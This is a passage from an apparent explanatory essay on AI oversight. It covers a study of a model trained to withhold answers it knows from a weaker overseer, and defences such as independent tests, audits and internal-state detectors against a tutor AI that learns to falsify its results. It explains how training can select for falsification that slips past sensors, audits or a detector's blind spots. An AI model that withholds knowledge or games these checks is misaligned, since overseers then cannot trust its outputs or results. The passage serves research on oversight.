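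Finke and colleagues argue that a good test model should withhold only answers its overseer couldn't find (selectivity), keep withholding them when people try to extract them (robustness), and still have the information (retention). Without retention, a failed attempt to extract an answer might only mean that the model no longer had it.

Finke and colleagues built a model like this for finding security flaws in computer code, using 250 easy and 250 hard examples. On the hard test examples, the original model found about 71% of the flaws and a weaker model, used as the overseer, found about 8%. On the easy ones, the two models found 98% and 91%. After training, the strongest test model resisted attempts to extract its answers much better than earlier ones, and its hidden reasoning still tended to contain the right answer. It only partly resisted further training, and the researchers don't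 claim it would withstand new or stronger methods.

This is a better test of extraction methods, but it covers a different failure from the human simulator. Finke and colleagues' model learned to withhold an answer it had already put into words. A human simulator has only learned to answer as a person would, and the predictor may never have put the fact into words. A method could therefore work on one and fail on the other.

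### Defences against a tutor that adapts

Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets and put no pressure on any AI system to evade their detectors. The tutor company would be training its tutor the whole time, so it needs defences that still work when training favours whatever gets past them.

One response could be to add measurements. Suppose each method of falsifying results has a 10% chance of fooling each of three independent tests. Only one method in 1,000 would fool all three, but if training explores 10,000 methods, about ten will succeed, and training will reward those most. If all three results pass through the same computer file, changing that file is enough to falsify them all. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, partly because sufficiently complex plans may defeat them all. They also think it is dangerous to keep adding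 sensors to protect a diamond from the AI that is supposed to guard it.

A test's independence from the tutor matters more than the number of tests. If pupils take a paper test in a room without phones, and people who have no contact with the tutor mark it, the tutor can affect the result almost only through what pupils have learned, including any drilling for the test's format. This defence doesn't weaken as training continues, because there are few other ways to affect the result that the tutor could discover. It also makes an accurate predictor of results useful again, since the recorded result is now close to what pupils have learned.

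Later audits are harder to use as a reward. In the phone example, cheating raises the predicted outcome from 0.60 to 0.95. If the company retests 2% of pupils in person and catches 80% of the cheating among them, it detects 1.6% of all cheating. To cancel a gain of 0.35, the penalty for each detected case would have to be about 22, when a pass is worth only 1. Such rare, large penalties make training erratic. If the company rewards the tutor for predicted audit findings instead of waiting two years, the tutor can earn as much reward by fooling the auditor as by succeeding, as in the profit stories.

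An audit stays more reliable when it plays no part in the reward, as with the other checks kept out of training, and it can reveal that the tutor has begun to falsify results. But if the company keeps changing the tutor until one version passes, it is also selecting for tutors that fool the audit, though much more slowly than training on the audit would.

Detectors that read the predictor's internal calculations are the least certain defence, and one with a good average score may still fail. Suppose a detector stops 95% of falsifying plans and, by mistake, 40% of honest ones, and that a stopped plan earns nothing. If its misses are random, falsifying earns 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05 on average, while honest teaching earns 0.6 × 0.60, or 0.36, so training favours honesty. But if the detector always misses one kind of falsification, that kind earns 0.95 every time, and the tutor will learn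 it, just as an agent can learn the harmful plans that a veto misses.

If the predictor and the detector were kept fixed and separate from the tutor, training couldn't change the calculations the detector reads. But the tutor could still learn which plans the detector classifies as normal. Roger and colleagues think some tampering is acceptable as long as the detector eventually learns from it. Someone first has to find the cases the detector missed, though, which here means testing pupils in a way the tutor can't influence.
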